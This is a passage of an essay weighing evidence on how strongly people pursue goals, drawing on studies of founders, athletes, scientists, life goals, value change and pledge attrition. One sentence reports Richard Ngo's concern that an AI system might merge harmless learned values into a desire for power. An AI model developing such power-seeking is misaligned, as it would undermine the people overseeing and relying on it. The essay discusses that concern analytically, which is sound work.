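Max H replied to Millidge that most mundane activity involves fairly strong optimisation. Suppose Farah drives a bus and has two children. On Tuesday she has to work a late shift, attend a school play and get her father's prescription, with £30 to last until payday. At noon the school moves the play forward by an hour. She swaps shifts with a colleague, asks a neighbour to go to the chemist, and reaches the play just as it starts. If she had kept an hourly diary like the Texas students', it would have listed driving, talking on the telephone and sitting in a school hall, and the study might have counted the first two as habits.

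The reply seems right about persistence. Farah met an obstacle, found a way round it and kept to the same goals. People do this so often that they hardly notice, and counting habits doesn't reveal it. The score for optimisation power depends on the baseline, as it did for the cheese sandwich. Most parents in her position would have got to the play somehow, so her afternoon scores few bits compared with theirs. Each goal is small in scope, although many of them may serve a larger one, such as bringing up her children well.

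The reply can also explain some of the steps that people skip. Farah has perhaps thirty goals in an ordinary month, and she can't investigate all of them as thoroughly as Salamon recommends. If she types for only ten minutes a day, twenty hours of practice would save her five minutes a day. She would need 240 working days to recover the time she spent practising, so she is right not to bother. Neglecting one goal may be the best way to serve the other twenty-nine, and an observer who looks at one goal at a time will find weak optimisation for each of them.

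Saving effort doesn't explain Salamon's strongest example. If five hours spent comparing salaries led someone to a career that paid £1,000 a year more for thirty years, each of those hours would be worth £6,000. People who care about money but skip the comparison aren't saving their effort for something better, since they spend longer choosing a sofa.

The difference may lie in how quickly and how often people see the results of their choices. Farber's drivers made the same decision every day, saw their takings every night, and improved. The Dutch players could see all their options at once. Both groups did fairly well without being unusually strategic. In Salamon's examples, people never look at some of their options, and results come late or not at all. A taxi driver can learn within weeks what an extra hour on a busy Friday is worth, but someone who trained for the wrong career may never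 find out what the right one would have paid. None of these studies compares the two kinds of choice directly, so this explanation is only a plausible reading of the evidence.

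## Founders, athletes and researchers

The people Max H cited against Millidge, such as startup founders, professional athletes and AI researchers, seem to pursue their goals much harder than Farah does on an ordinary Tuesday. But nobody can tell how well they pursue those goals without knowing what they are. Two women may each work eighty hours a week running a bakery, one to get rich and the other so that she never has a boss again. The same bakery could be a mistake for the first and a good choice for the second.

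### What founders earn

Money is the easiest goal to check, and the typical founder does badly on it. Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, found that most people who go into business for themselves start on less than they could earn in a job, and that their earnings then grow more slowly. After ten years in business, the median gap is 35 per cent. The gap is similar across industries and on three measures of self-employment earnings, and Hamilton could not explain it by less able employees leaving to work for themselves.

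If a plumber could earn £40,000 at a firm but earns £26,000 working for herself, either she is pursuing money badly or she is giving up £14,000 for something she values more. Hamilton prefers the second explanation and concludes that self-employment has substantial non-monetary benefits.

Gustavo Manso, a finance professor, objected that such comparisons leave out the option to quit. Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, treats starting a business as an experiment that the founder can stop. Suppose a job pays 50 a year (in thousands of pounds) for ten years. A business would pay 80 a year with a chance of 1 in 4, and otherwise 30, and one year is enough to find out which. The three plans are worth

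- staying in the job: 10 × 50 = 500
- running the business for ten years whatever happens: 10 × (¼ × 80 + ¾ × 30) = 425
- trying the business and leaving after one bad year: ¼ × 800 + ¾ × (30 + 9 × 50) = 560

A survey of first-year founders would find three out of four earning 30 when they could be earning 50, although all of them had made the best choice for someone who wants money. A failed year may also raise a founder's later wages. Fortune (2016) reports that Manso followed the earnings of more than 5,000 Americans between 1979 and 2012, and that the payoff from self-employment often came as higher wages after a return to regular employment. Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, also found that people often move between self-employment and regular employment, a pattern consistent with experimentation.

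The option to quit explains why people try a business better than it explains why they stay. In the example, nobody who wanted money would still be earning 30 in the tenth year, yet Hamilton's gap is widest among people who have been in business that long. Some of them may earn more than they report. Wasserman (2017) notes in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* that Hamilton's data probably understate founders' incomes, but that correcting for this narrows the gap without closing it.

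Tax records show self-employment in a much more favourable light than surveys do. *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship* (Bhandari, Kass and colleagues, 2024) used American tax data for 2000 to 2015 because surveys tend to have small samples and to cut off the highest incomes. At 25, people who tried self-employment at some point earned about the same on average as similar people who stayed employees. By 55, they earned an estimated average of $134,000, compared with $79,000 for the employees. Most people who became self-employed had been earning more than similar people who made the move later, so starting a business wasn't usually a last resort for someone who couldn't find decent work.

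These averages are consistent with Hamilton's median. Among people who spent at least 12 of the 16 years in self-employment, Bhandari and colleagues found that about 57 per cent earned less than comparable employees, and that they received only 16 per cent of the group's income. The other 43 per cent therefore earned about seven times as much per person. Self-employment is a sensible bet for someone who cares only about average income, even though they will most likely earn less than they would as an employee.

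Most people who consider starting a business aren't trying to get rich. *The entrepreneurial process* (Bennett and Chatterji, 2023) reports a nationally representative survey in which about a third of Americans had had a business idea in the previous five years, and the vast majority of these ideas came from concerns about lifestyle. Fewer than half of the people who considered starting a business took even the easiest steps to check the idea, such as looking for competitors on the internet or talking to a friend. Checking matters even for people who mainly want a pleasant life, since a bakery that fails because there is a cheaper one nearby won't give its owner that.

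### Keeping control of the company

A founder with larger ambitions has to choose between building the biggest company she can and staying in charge of it. Investors, co-founders and experienced managers bring money and skill, and they want a say in return. In *The founder's dilemma* (2008), Wasserman calls this a choice between being "rich" and being "king".

In a 2017 study, Wasserman collected data on 6,130 American startups and gave each founder one point for still being chief executive and one for still controlling the board. Each point went with a lower company valuation, by about 15 per cent when he compared the same company at different times and about 18 per cent across all the responses. Wasserman gives these falls as 17.1 and 22.0 per cent, but those figures are how much more a company is worth with one point less of founder control. He calculated them from differences of 0.158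 and 0.199 in the logarithm of the value.

Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of the five seats on its board. The board then replaced him as chief executive with a professional manager, who sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admits he could never have created that much value, but he regretted the decisions that lost him the job. At his next company, New Relic, he put in his own money for as long as he could, kept control of the board and stayed chief executive.

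Cirne's second choice is more informative than his first, because by then he had seen how much value a founder can create by giving up control. If his goal was to build the most valuable company possible, he pursued that goal less well the second time. More likely, he wanted to run the company and pursued that goal carefully.

Wasserman's figures are less conclusive than the story suggests. A board may hire a new chief executive just when a company is starting to grow quickly, in which case the growth partly explains the hire. A founder's wealth also depends on her share of the company as well as its value. If she gives a co-founder enough shares to cut her own holding from 60 to 50 per cent, the company has to be worth a fifth more before she breaks even. And "she wanted control" is an easy excuse for any founder whose company stays small. A researcher could test that explanation by asking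 founders at the start whether they would rather have control or wealth, then seeing who turns investors away.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues tested whether founders do better when they work more like scientists. Their first trial, reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), followed 116 Italian startups for about a year. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three more in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms.

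In each trial, the researchers assigned firms at random to one of two courses. Both courses had the same number of sessions and covered the same tools, including interviews, surveys and comparisons between two versions of a product. Each instructor taught both. Founders in the control group used the tools however they liked. Founders in the second group also learned to write down a theory of why customers would pay, derive predictions that could turn out false, test them and revise the theory. One founder in the second group, who sold electronics in Britain, believed that his customers wanted a solution to their problem and didn't care about technical details. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and left others as they were. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better.

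The scientific course changed what founders did in several ways:

- They were 9.8 percentage points more likely to give up the project, in a sample where 34 per cent of firms did so, and they gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier.
- They were 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one radical change to what they sold or to whom.
- They were 3.7 points less likely to make more than two such changes.
- They earned about €7,000 more revenue on average.

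The revenue figure is the least reliable, because many firms earned nothing, one earned almost €1.5 million, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four trials taken separately.

Camuffo and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. A founder has an idea with an estimated chance of success p, expects the next idea she could explore to have a chance q, and won't commit to anything below a threshold t. She then follows three rules:

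- if p is above t, commit to the idea
- if p is below t but q is above it, switch to the next idea
- if both are below t, give up

With p = 0.2, q = 0.35 and t = 0.3, she switches. If the course makes her more sceptical and t rises to 0.4, she gives up. If it also makes her better at finding promising ideas, so that q rises to 0.45, she switches and is less likely to need another change soon. They think the course has both effects but that the added doubt is stronger, which would explain why more founders quit while fewer of them keep changing direction. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

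Quitting more often is an improvement only if founders give up the right projects. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024) studied this in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, using 382 founders from the second and third trials. About 45 per cent of those who took the scientific course abandoned their projects during the study, compared with 32 per cent of the control group. Two consultants who didn't know which founders had taken which course scored the original pitches, and the projects the scientific group abandoned scored no higher than those the control group abandoned. The scientific group also lowered their estimates of their projects within the first eight weeks, while the control group's estimates stayed roughly level at first and fell later.

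Coali and colleagues report that 20 per cent of the surviving projects in the scientific group obtained outside funding, compared with 10 per cent in the control group. By itself this proves little, since a group that drops its weakest projects will have better ones left. But the scientific group also did better among everyone who started, with about 12 per cent finding funding compared with 7 per cent of the control group. Its higher rate of quitting therefore didn't lead to fewer successes. The control group mostly reached the same decision to quit, but later, and about five years on it had abandoned a larger share of its projects than the scientific group.

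These gains suggest that founders who never take such a course don't use what they know as well as they could. Both groups had the same tools, so the extra instruction should have changed nothing if founders were already using them well. Many seem to hold on to weak ideas for months longer than necessary, or to change direction repeatedly without learning much. If so, some of what looks like persistence is only a failure to check whether an idea is working. The gains came even though the course changed founders' habits only slightly. Interviewers rated how scientifically each founder made decisions from 0 to 5. The average was 2.2, and the scientific course raised it by 0.3.

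The founders were mostly at an early stage and had applied for a free course, so they may not resemble people who build very large companies. Room for improvement also doesn't prove weak effort, since Olympic sprinters benefit from a coach too. A founder who mainly wants to be a founder, because of the status or because friends are doing it, has less reason to run a test that might end the project. Still, few people would choose to spend a year learning what they could have learned in three months.

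### Practice, talent and medals

An athlete's goal looks clearer than a founder's, because a race ranks everybody who finishes. An athlete's effort is also easier to count. Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016) pooled earlier studies of deliberate practice, which is training designed to improve performance, in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports*. They found that differences in deliberate practice statistically accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in athletes' performance overall, but only 1 per cent among elite athletes.

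If practice accounts for 18 per cent of the variance in athletes' performance, the correlation between the two is about 0.42. An athlete who has practised one standard deviation more than average can then expect to be ahead of about 66 per cent of the others, compared with 50 per cent for an athlete with average practice. At the elite level, the correlation is 0.1, and an athlete with the same extra practice can expect to be ahead of about 54 per cent.

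Athletes need training to reach an Olympic final, but nearly everyone at that level has trained for years, so hours of practice explain little about who wins. Genes, coaching, injuries and luck on the day matter more. The eight runners in a final are probably all more persistent than almost anyone else in the stadium, but winning is poor evidence that the gold medallist was more persistent than the runner who came last.

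The practice also doesn't have to start early or be limited to one discipline. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on athletes, scientists, musicians and chess players. The best young performers and the best adults were mostly different people, with an overlap of about one in ten. Outstanding juniors had usually practised one discipline intensively and improved fast. Adults who reached world class had typically practised their main discipline less when young, tried others, and improved more gradually at first.

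Single-minded training may not be the mark of a strong optimiser. A twelve-year-old who swims before and after school and has no time for any other sport looks far more driven than a classmate who plays tennis on Mondays and football on Thursdays. The swimmer's approach is probably the right one for winning a junior title, but the classmate's may be better for winning an Olympic medal at 25, even though the classmate quite possibly never planned it.

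Early success can still help predict adult success, even when most adult stars were not junior stars. Consider a hypothetical sport with 100 junior stars, 100,000 other juniors and, later, 100 adult stars, ten of whom were junior stars. A junior star has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an adult star, compared with 0.09 per cent for any other junior. The evidence is also correlational, and talented children may be able to succeed despite a relaxed start.

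One explanation Güllich and colleagues consider is that trying several disciplines helps people find the one that suits them. Trying several sports first is a way of choosing a career, while training hard is optimisation within it. People often do one without the other. A rower may take up the sport because her school is next to a river, then spend fifteen years weighing her food, sleeping at fixed hours and rebuilding her stroke every winter.

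### What scientists give up, and for what

The evidence that people care about something besides pay is better for researchers than for athletes. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared the job offers that each biologist received at the end of training. Employers that let their scientists take part in open research and publish tended to offer the same person a lower salary than employers that did not.

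Comparing offers to the same person was important because abler people can get higher offers whichever job they take. Suppose Priya, who is very able, is offered £80,000 for a job that doesn't let her publish research and £70,000 for one that does, while Jon is offered £60,000 and £50,000 for the same two kinds of job. If Priya takes the research job and Jon takes the other, comparing their salaries would suggest that research pays £10,000 more, even though each of them would earn £10,000 less by choosing it.

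Accepting a lower salary in order to publish is stronger evidence that a person cares about science than saying that science matters. But publishing can also be an investment, because it builds a reputation that other employers will pay for. Even when publishing isn't an investment, Stern's result doesn't show whether scientists want to discover things or to be known for discovering them.

The problems researchers choose suggest that the second motive, or at least the need to keep a job, has a lot of influence. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, used millions of papers and patents from three decades to study which chemical relationships biomedical researchers investigate. They drew a network in which each chemical is a point and each published relationship is a line joining two chemicals. A chemical with many lines counts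 as important, and a problem counts as difficult if it connects two chemicals that were far apart in the network.

Researchers mostly added links around chemicals already well known, and they became more cautious over time. Rzhetsky and colleagues then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network. The cautious strategy worked well while a field was new, and it suited careers that depend on steady output. In a mature field, riskier strategies uncovered the network much more efficiently. Discovery also went faster if scientists published their failures, so that others didn't repeat them.

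A hypothetical example shows how sensible people can produce this result. A safe problem has a 90 per cent chance of yielding a result worth 1, and a risky problem has a 10 per cent chance of yielding one worth 20. The risky problem is worth 2 on average and the safe one 0.9, so science gains most if ten chemists all take risky problems. But each of them would then have a 90 per cent chance of finishing a three-year contract with no result. A chemist who picks the safe problem is optimising fairly well for a permanent post, but poorly for the discovery she may describe in her grant application.

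The mathematician Richard Hamming made much the same complaint about colleagues at Bell Labs, the research centre of the American telephone company AT&T. In his talk *You and Your Research* (1986), Hamming recalled asking the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were. Some time later, he asked which important problems they were working on, and then why they were working on anything else. The chemists no longer welcomed his company after that. Hamming considered a problem important only if somebody had a reasonable way to attack it, so even a problem as grand as time travel didn't qualify.

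Hamming's question separates skill at choosing problems from skill at solving them, which can be hard to tell apart in a good career. A chemist may design excellent experiments and find a way around every failed reaction, yet have inherited the topic from a supervisor. Hamming's evidence that asking the question helps is weak, however. One chemist from the table later told him that he had thought about it all summer but hadn't changed his research. That chemist went on to a distinguished career, and Hamming never heard of the others again. Hamming was picking out the one success at the table and looking for what was special about him.

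### The luckiest of a million

The same thing happens on a larger scale whenever someone names a famous founder to show how strongly humans can optimise. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that most new ventures fail badly, a few succeed wildly, and even professional investors can't tell in advance which ones will succeed wildly. People hear mostly about those few. We can see how misleading this can be by supposing that nobody steers at all and calculating how many bits of optimisation power the most successful person would seem to have.

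Let N people each make one blind attempt, so that every result is a random draw from the baseline. One attempt has a chance of 2^−b of scoring at least b bits. The chance that at least one of the N attempts does so is

1 − (1 − 2^−b)^N.

When b = log₂ N, each attempt has a chance of 1 in N, so on average one person gets that far. The expected score of the best attempt is slightly higher, because the winner sometimes beats that mark by a wide margin:

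expected bits = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ÷ ln 2 ≈ log₂ N + 0.83,

where ln 2 is about 0.69 and the approximation is good once N is more than a handful.

| Blind attempts | log₂ N | Expected bits for the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 20.8 |

The founder of the billion-pound company scored 19.9 bits against the baseline of a random adult. If success were a lottery with those odds, a country of a million adults would produce about one such founder, who might still credit their success to habits such as getting up early.

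A fair correction is to subtract log₂ N from the winner's score, where N is the number of people in the field. The chance that the luckiest of them beats log₂ N by k bits or more is about 2^−k once k is more than two or three. For a field of a million, log₂ N is about 20, so a score of 25 bits is 5 bits over, and luck would produce a lead that large about 3 per cent of the time. N is hard to know because it should include everyone whose success would have made them the example instead, and nobody keeps a list of them.

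Founders differ in skill, and the most successful are probably both skilled and lucky. But fame alone can't show how much of each they had, because some founders would become famous even if success depended only on luck.

The calculation has a different meaning when one person makes all the attempts. Someone who tries a hundred things blindly and keeps the best has improved on a single try by about six bits, although the method is slow and wasteful. An investor who backs a hundred startups is doing something similar. The bits should be credited to whoever does the selecting, so if I pick the best of a hundred founders, they come from my search and we learn little from them about that founder.

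Choosing a career is a search of this kind, and it can matter more than working hard afterwards. Suppose a child tries six sports and stays with the one she is best at. If talent for one sport were unrelated to talent for the next, she could expect to score 3.5 bits against other children, compared with 1.4 for a child who tried only one, a gain of 2.1 bits. One standard deviation of extra practice would move an average athlete from the top 50 per cent to the top 34 per cent, a gain of about 0.6 bits, using the overall correlation of 0.42 and assuming that practice causes the improvement. Real talents overlap, so the gain from choosing a sport would be smaller than 2.1 bits, but it may still be larger than the gain from extra practice.

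Max H's examples therefore look like stronger evidence of optimisation within a career than in the choice of one. This fits well with Elias Schmied's view that people learn the role of founder from other founders, since someone can play a role with enormous energy without having compared it with any other.

### Evidence that luck can't easily explain

Repeated success is much more informative than a single success. If 10,000 founders each have a 1 in 100 chance of building a large company by luck, about 100 will do so. If those 100 start again, luck alone should give about one of them a second large company. A second success for 20 of them would show that something other than luck carried over between companies. An observer can count the second success as 6.6 bits, without subtracting anything for the number of founders, provided she chose the founder before the second company succeeded or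 failed.

Whatever carries over from one success to the next might not be steering. A founder who has succeeded once has money, contacts and a reputation that can help the next venture. Such founders should be compared with people who have the same advantages for another reason, such as heirs or retired footballers who go into business. Repeated wins in sport are clearer evidence, because a medal gives an athlete no head start in the next race, but they may reflect lasting talent as much as effort.

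Recovery from setbacks is better evidence of persistence, if the observer selects people by the setback and not by how things turned out. Memoirs are a biased sample because they come mostly from people who succeeded. Nearly every successful founder can describe the month when the money ran out, but so could thousands of unsuccessful founders who were never asked. A fairer study would need to find, for example, every young company that lost its largest customer in a given year, and record what each founder did next. Those who rang other customers, cut costs or redesigned the product were steering towards the goal, even if their companies later closed. The same method would work for athletes with torn ligaments and for researchers whose main result failed to replicate.

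A change of method that requires sacrifice can show which goal someone is pursuing and how hard they are pursuing it. A swimmer who rebuilds her stroke will lose races for a season. A chemist who gives up the technique that made his reputation becomes a beginner again, and a founder who hands over the chief executive's job loses the part of the work she may have liked best. Habit, comfort and pride give people reasons to carry on as before, so someone who changes anyway probably cares more about the result than about those things.

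Change can also be aimless. Founders in the trials who made five or six radical changes had to pay for each one, and the scientific course made this less common. To judge whether a change is aimless, it helps to know whether the person said beforehand what result would make them change. The electronics seller had done this. If the memory cards he advertised as solutions had sold no better than the rest, he would have had reason within weeks to doubt his theory about his customers.

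## Long-term goals in reflective people

Founders sell their companies and athletes retire, so even a goal someone pursues intensely may last for only part of their life. Max H's reply to Millidge also discussed reflective people in general, who might work out what matters most to them and organise everything else around it. Lukas Gloor's idea of a life goal describes what that would involve.

### Life goals and life plans

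Gloor defines a life goal as a terminal objective towards which someone has successfully adopted an "optimizing mindset". "Terminal" means that the person wants it for its own sake. The mindset has three marks:

1. The person tries to prevent the objective, or their intention to pursue it, from changing.
2. They let it count everywhere in their life, not only at work or within one role.
3. They look for more efficient ways to pursue it, such as learning new skills or changing their own psychology.

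Gloor uses the term "life plan" for an objective that someone pursues without this mindset. A life plan usually serves some need. For example, an academic career can satisfy a person's curiosity and wish for status. People can achieve impressive things by following a life plan. The hospital doctor who fights for her patients but never considers other ways of saving lives is following a life plan.

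People who change their life plans can usually describe the change as progress, while those who change a life goal are more likely to say that their past self feels like a different person. Gloor admits that life plans and life goals aren't sharply distinct, since both grow out of the ways people meet their needs, and enough hardship can make anyone abandon either. But someone with a life goal has come to identify with the objective more than with the needs that first made it attractive.

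A life goal doesn't have to be a quantity to maximise. Gloor's example is Achilles, who wants to be the bravest warrior and so joins any battle without hesitation. If he wanted to maximise his chance of fame, he would at least consider whether he was likely to survive enough battles to become famous. Being a good parent is similar, because it means living up to a role day by day. Gloor suggests that success at such goals may be closer to pass or fail than to a score. If so, someone can have a life goal and still be a satisficer.

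The definition includes the word "successfully" because people deceive themselves. Someone may protect the belief that they care about an objective while mostly meeting their own needs without realising it. For example, a man may read about climate change every night and correct his friends' mistakes about it, but never work out which of his own actions would reduce emissions most. He may be optimising quite hard to keep seeing himself as someone who cares about the climate.

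### Two researchers with equal output

Suppose Leila and Marcus both work on malaria vaccines. They publish equally good papers, work the same hours, and have worked around the same failed experiments. Their results at work therefore show the same optimisation power and persistence, but Leila and Marcus differ on Gloor's marks.

| Mark | Leila | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Guards the goal against change | Turned down a job at a cosmetics firm because she feared she would stop caring about malaria | Would happily switch to asthma if his department did |
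| Lets it count everywhere | Gives money for bed nets and moved house to be near a trial site | Rarely thinks about malaria at weekends |
| Looks for better ways | Dropped her own vaccine when another group's looked stronger, and learned statistics to help test theirs | Improves his experiments but never compares his project with others |

Leila seems to have a life goal, while Marcus seems to have a life plan. Her goal is much wider in scope than his plan, but an observer who only counted papers could not tell.

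She might still be protecting a belief about herself. One test is whether she would help to end malaria when it brought her no credit. Suppose a rival laboratory could finish its vaccine a year sooner with her unpublished data. If she finds a new reason to delay every week, perhaps she mainly wants the admiration that Byrnes's theory of approval describes. One refusal would prove little, since she may doubt the rival's competence or need the data for her students' papers. Failing the test can count against a life goal, but passing it doesn't prove that someone has one, since Marcus might send his data the same afternoon out of ordinary decency.

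### What people would want if they knew more

Gloor also describes a woman with agoraphobia whose life goal centres on spending happy moments near her house. The goal might meet all three marks and still be a way of coping with fear, one she would drop if the fear went away.

Coherent extrapolated volition, the goal Max H named, is meant to deal with such cases. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 as a target for a very powerful AI. Roughly, it is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It is "extrapolated" because it concerns the wishes of these improved people, and "coherent" because the AI would act on those wishes only where they agree. In Yudkowsky's illustration, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box B would satisfy his wish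 even though he asked for box A.

These improved people would arguably also optimise more strongly. In many of Salamon's examples, people pursue their goals weakly because they lack information or because getting it takes effort. Someone who trains for a career without comparing salaries would surely compare them if it took a second. People who thought faster would also have time to notice when their aims conflict and do something about it.

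This is a good reason to expect people to pursue their existing goals better, but a weaker reason to expect them to adopt larger ones. A manager who could foresee how little a promotion would please her might stop pursuing it and start going home at five. Extra speed can also mean less work, as it did for Tom and his dictionary. Whether knowledge makes people more ambitious depends on what they learn, which is hard to predict.

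Reflection may also fail to pick out one goal. Gloor points out that people can adopt a procedure instead of a goal, such as acting on whatever they would conclude after long thought under ideal conditions. But ideas such as "a good life for me" have more than one defensible meaning. One person may do everything possible to live for a billion years, accepting decades of inconvenience, while another would rather enjoy an ordinary lifespan. Gloor thinks that two people could follow the same procedure and reach different goals, and that small differences at the start could change which goal a person reaches. Yudkowsky's proposal handles disagreement between people by having the AI act only where they agree, but that doesn't help someone who, after long thought, still finds four goals equally attractive.

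### When people welcome a change of goal

Gloor's first mark, guarding a goal against change, is where people least resemble the utility maximiser. A maximiser would normally resist any change to its utility function, because a future self with other aims would do worse by its present ones. The blogger nostalgebraist argues that people often allow their goals to change, or even welcome it, and gives several examples:

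- Some people eat meat for years, then come to care about animals and stop. Usually the concern is new and wasn't hidden in them all along.
- A believer who wanted above all to serve God, and who then loses their faith, needs something else to do.
- Mathematicians with a lifelong passion for their subject once hadn't heard of it.
- Some people have children partly because they expect parenthood to give them values that they don't yet have.

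The last example is the hardest to reconcile with the view that people have fixed goals, because these parents choose to change their goals without quite knowing what they will come to care about.

According to nostalgebraist, people can maximise, but they do so for subgoals. A man looking for the cheapest flight to Lisbon may behave much like a maximiser for half an hour, but he doesn't decide to go to Lisbon, or what his holidays are for, in that way. As further evidence, nostalgebraist notes that people seek power less than a maximiser would, although power helps with almost any goal, and that those who do seek it often want it for its own sake.

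One commenter answered that people do have a fixed top goal, which is to keep their bodies healthy. Few people can be talked out of eating or taking shelter. But another commenter pointed to martyrs, who, like hunger strikers, put a cause first.

I think a better answer is that people welcome only some changes to their values. Hardly anyone would take a pill that made them enjoy cruelty, however pleasant its effects, so people do guard some of their values. The parents may also have wanted a meaningful life all along and seen children as a way to get one. But "a meaningful life" fits almost any change, including the decision not to have children. Refusing the pill is clearer evidence, but it shows only that people reject some changes, which they can do without maximising anything.

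### How values become simpler

In *Value systematization*, AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how a broad goal might develop from many narrower values. An agent learns to treat its old values as examples of a simpler, broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Someone who dislikes litter, oil spills and the felling of old trees may come to see all three as harm to nature and become an environmentalist. A child who likes winning games may grow into an adult who wants to achieve something large.

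Ngo thinks people balance simplicity against what he calls conservatism, which means preserving the values they already have. Suppose Noor believes in keeping promises, helping her friends and giving to strangers in need. If she replaces these with the single aim of doing the most good, she can decide what to do when a promise to a friend conflicts with a stranger's emergency. But she also has to break a promise whenever breaking it would do even slightly more good. Utilitarians accept such conclusions, and Ngo suggests this is why utilitarianism mostly attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

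Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls concretisation. Someone who begins by wanting to do good in general may, after some years, care mainly about one cause. They may seem just as dedicated as before, but they would no longer drop the cause if they learned of a better one. Ngo's main interest is AI, where the worry is that a system might acquire several harmless values in training, such as curiosity and a liking for new tools, and then combine them into a desire for power.

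Ngo writes that people's instinct to systematise is strongest in morality, and that they rarely feel any urge to systematise their taste in food. A reply, *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, suggests this may be true only of modern, educated Westerners, who learned the habit from science and then applied it to their values. If that is right, a highly reflective person from another tradition might feel no need to find one principle behind everything they care about.

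Another critic doubted that many self-described utilitarians have systematised their values at all. In this critic's view, they often resemble a somewhat confused verbal part of the mind fighting, and sometimes suppressing, the other parts. This is close to Gloor's warning about people who protect a belief. Ngo doesn't recommend that people systematise their values completely.

Millidge wrote in his essay that many people, when asked, want less influence from habit and instinct and more from explicit planning. Jan Kulveit raised a related objection, guessing that many people, including some of the smartest, would enjoy being more spontaneous and instinctive. Millidge replied that he was unsure whether the wish for more planning would survive reflection. Neither had survey data, but it is easy to imagine a thoughtful person who, after years of careful planning, uses that skill to arrange a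 life that needs very little planning.

Elsewhere, Ngo suggests why a goal might last even if nobody protects it. People start with a few early values and adopt strategies that serve them. They then come to value those strategies for their own sake and build further strategies around them. Ngo compares this to the genes for chlorophyll, which evolution rarely alters because so many other genes depend on them. Someone may go into medicine to please a parent and still be practising thirty years later because their friendships, marriage and identity have come to depend on it.

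### Do long-term goals last?

Members of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages donations to effective charities, promise to give at least a tenth of their income until they retire. Nobody enforces this 10% Pledge, so it is a fairly good test of whether a chosen goal lasts. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that members drop out faster than the organisation had thought. The organisation still expects the average new member to give about $100,000 over a lifetime.

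The average donation can be high even if most members stop giving. In a hypothetical group of ten, if one member gives $820,000 and the other nine give $20,000 each before stopping, the average is also $100,000. One reader of an earlier evaluation saw a similar pattern in its data. Most members gave less over time or stopped, while the wealthiest 5 to 10 per cent increased their donations enough to raise the average.

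In that earlier data, the share of members who recorded any donation fell in the years after the pledge and seemed to level off at about 30 per cent. But members may give without recording it. In the discussion of *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* (2023), one member wrote that they had kept the pledge for ten years while barely reporting anything. The true share is 30 per cent if none of the members who record nothing are still giving, and 65 per cent if half of them are, so we can't tell whether the typical member keeps giving.

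Members who first tried a temporary Trial Pledge were much more likely to keep the 10% Pledge than the average member. Perhaps the trial helped them form a habit of giving, or perhaps it discouraged people who would have quit from taking the 10% Pledge. Many members also joined too recently to show whether people keep the pledge for decades. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* counts about 600 new 10% Pledges in 2023 and 900 in 2024, and growth of 24 per cent in 2025 implies roughly 1,100 more.

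Stopping donations doesn't always mean giving up the goal behind them. A member might leave a bank for a badly paid job at a charity and decide that the work is now their contribution. Another might lose all interest in charity but never cancel the standing order. The figures are therefore evidence of how long people keep donating, but only indirect evidence of how long they care about doing good.

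People may also be poor judges of how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. People of all ages reported more past change than people ten years younger predicted for the same decade of life.

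Part of this gap could arise without any illusion. Suppose you rate your own sociability at 4 out of 7 and think that in ten years it is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Your best guess is still 4, so you predict no change even though you expect to change by one point. Another of their experiments is harder to explain in this way. On average, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now. A change in taste in any direction makes the future ticket less valuable, so people who expected to change should have offered less for it.

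Taste in music is very different from a life goal, but if people make the same mistake about their values, they will do too little to protect them. Leila turned down the cosmetics firm because she expected it to change her. Other people may face a similar danger without seeing it.

### Judging how coherent people and animals are

Max H expected smarter people to pursue their goals more strongly. If so, their behaviour might also fit a single goal better. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, suspected the opposite. His "hot mess theory" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

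To test it, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) recruited 14 volunteers, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of the volunteers listed 60 entities between them, including AI models, animals and plants, well-known people, and institutions. Five judges then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. The instructions described coherence as how well the entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function or a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The judges didn't know the theory, and each saw the list in a random order.

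Within each category, the judges ranked the more intelligent entities as less coherent. Humans followed the same pattern as other living things. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the word in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. He also notes that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because people understand less of crows' behaviour.

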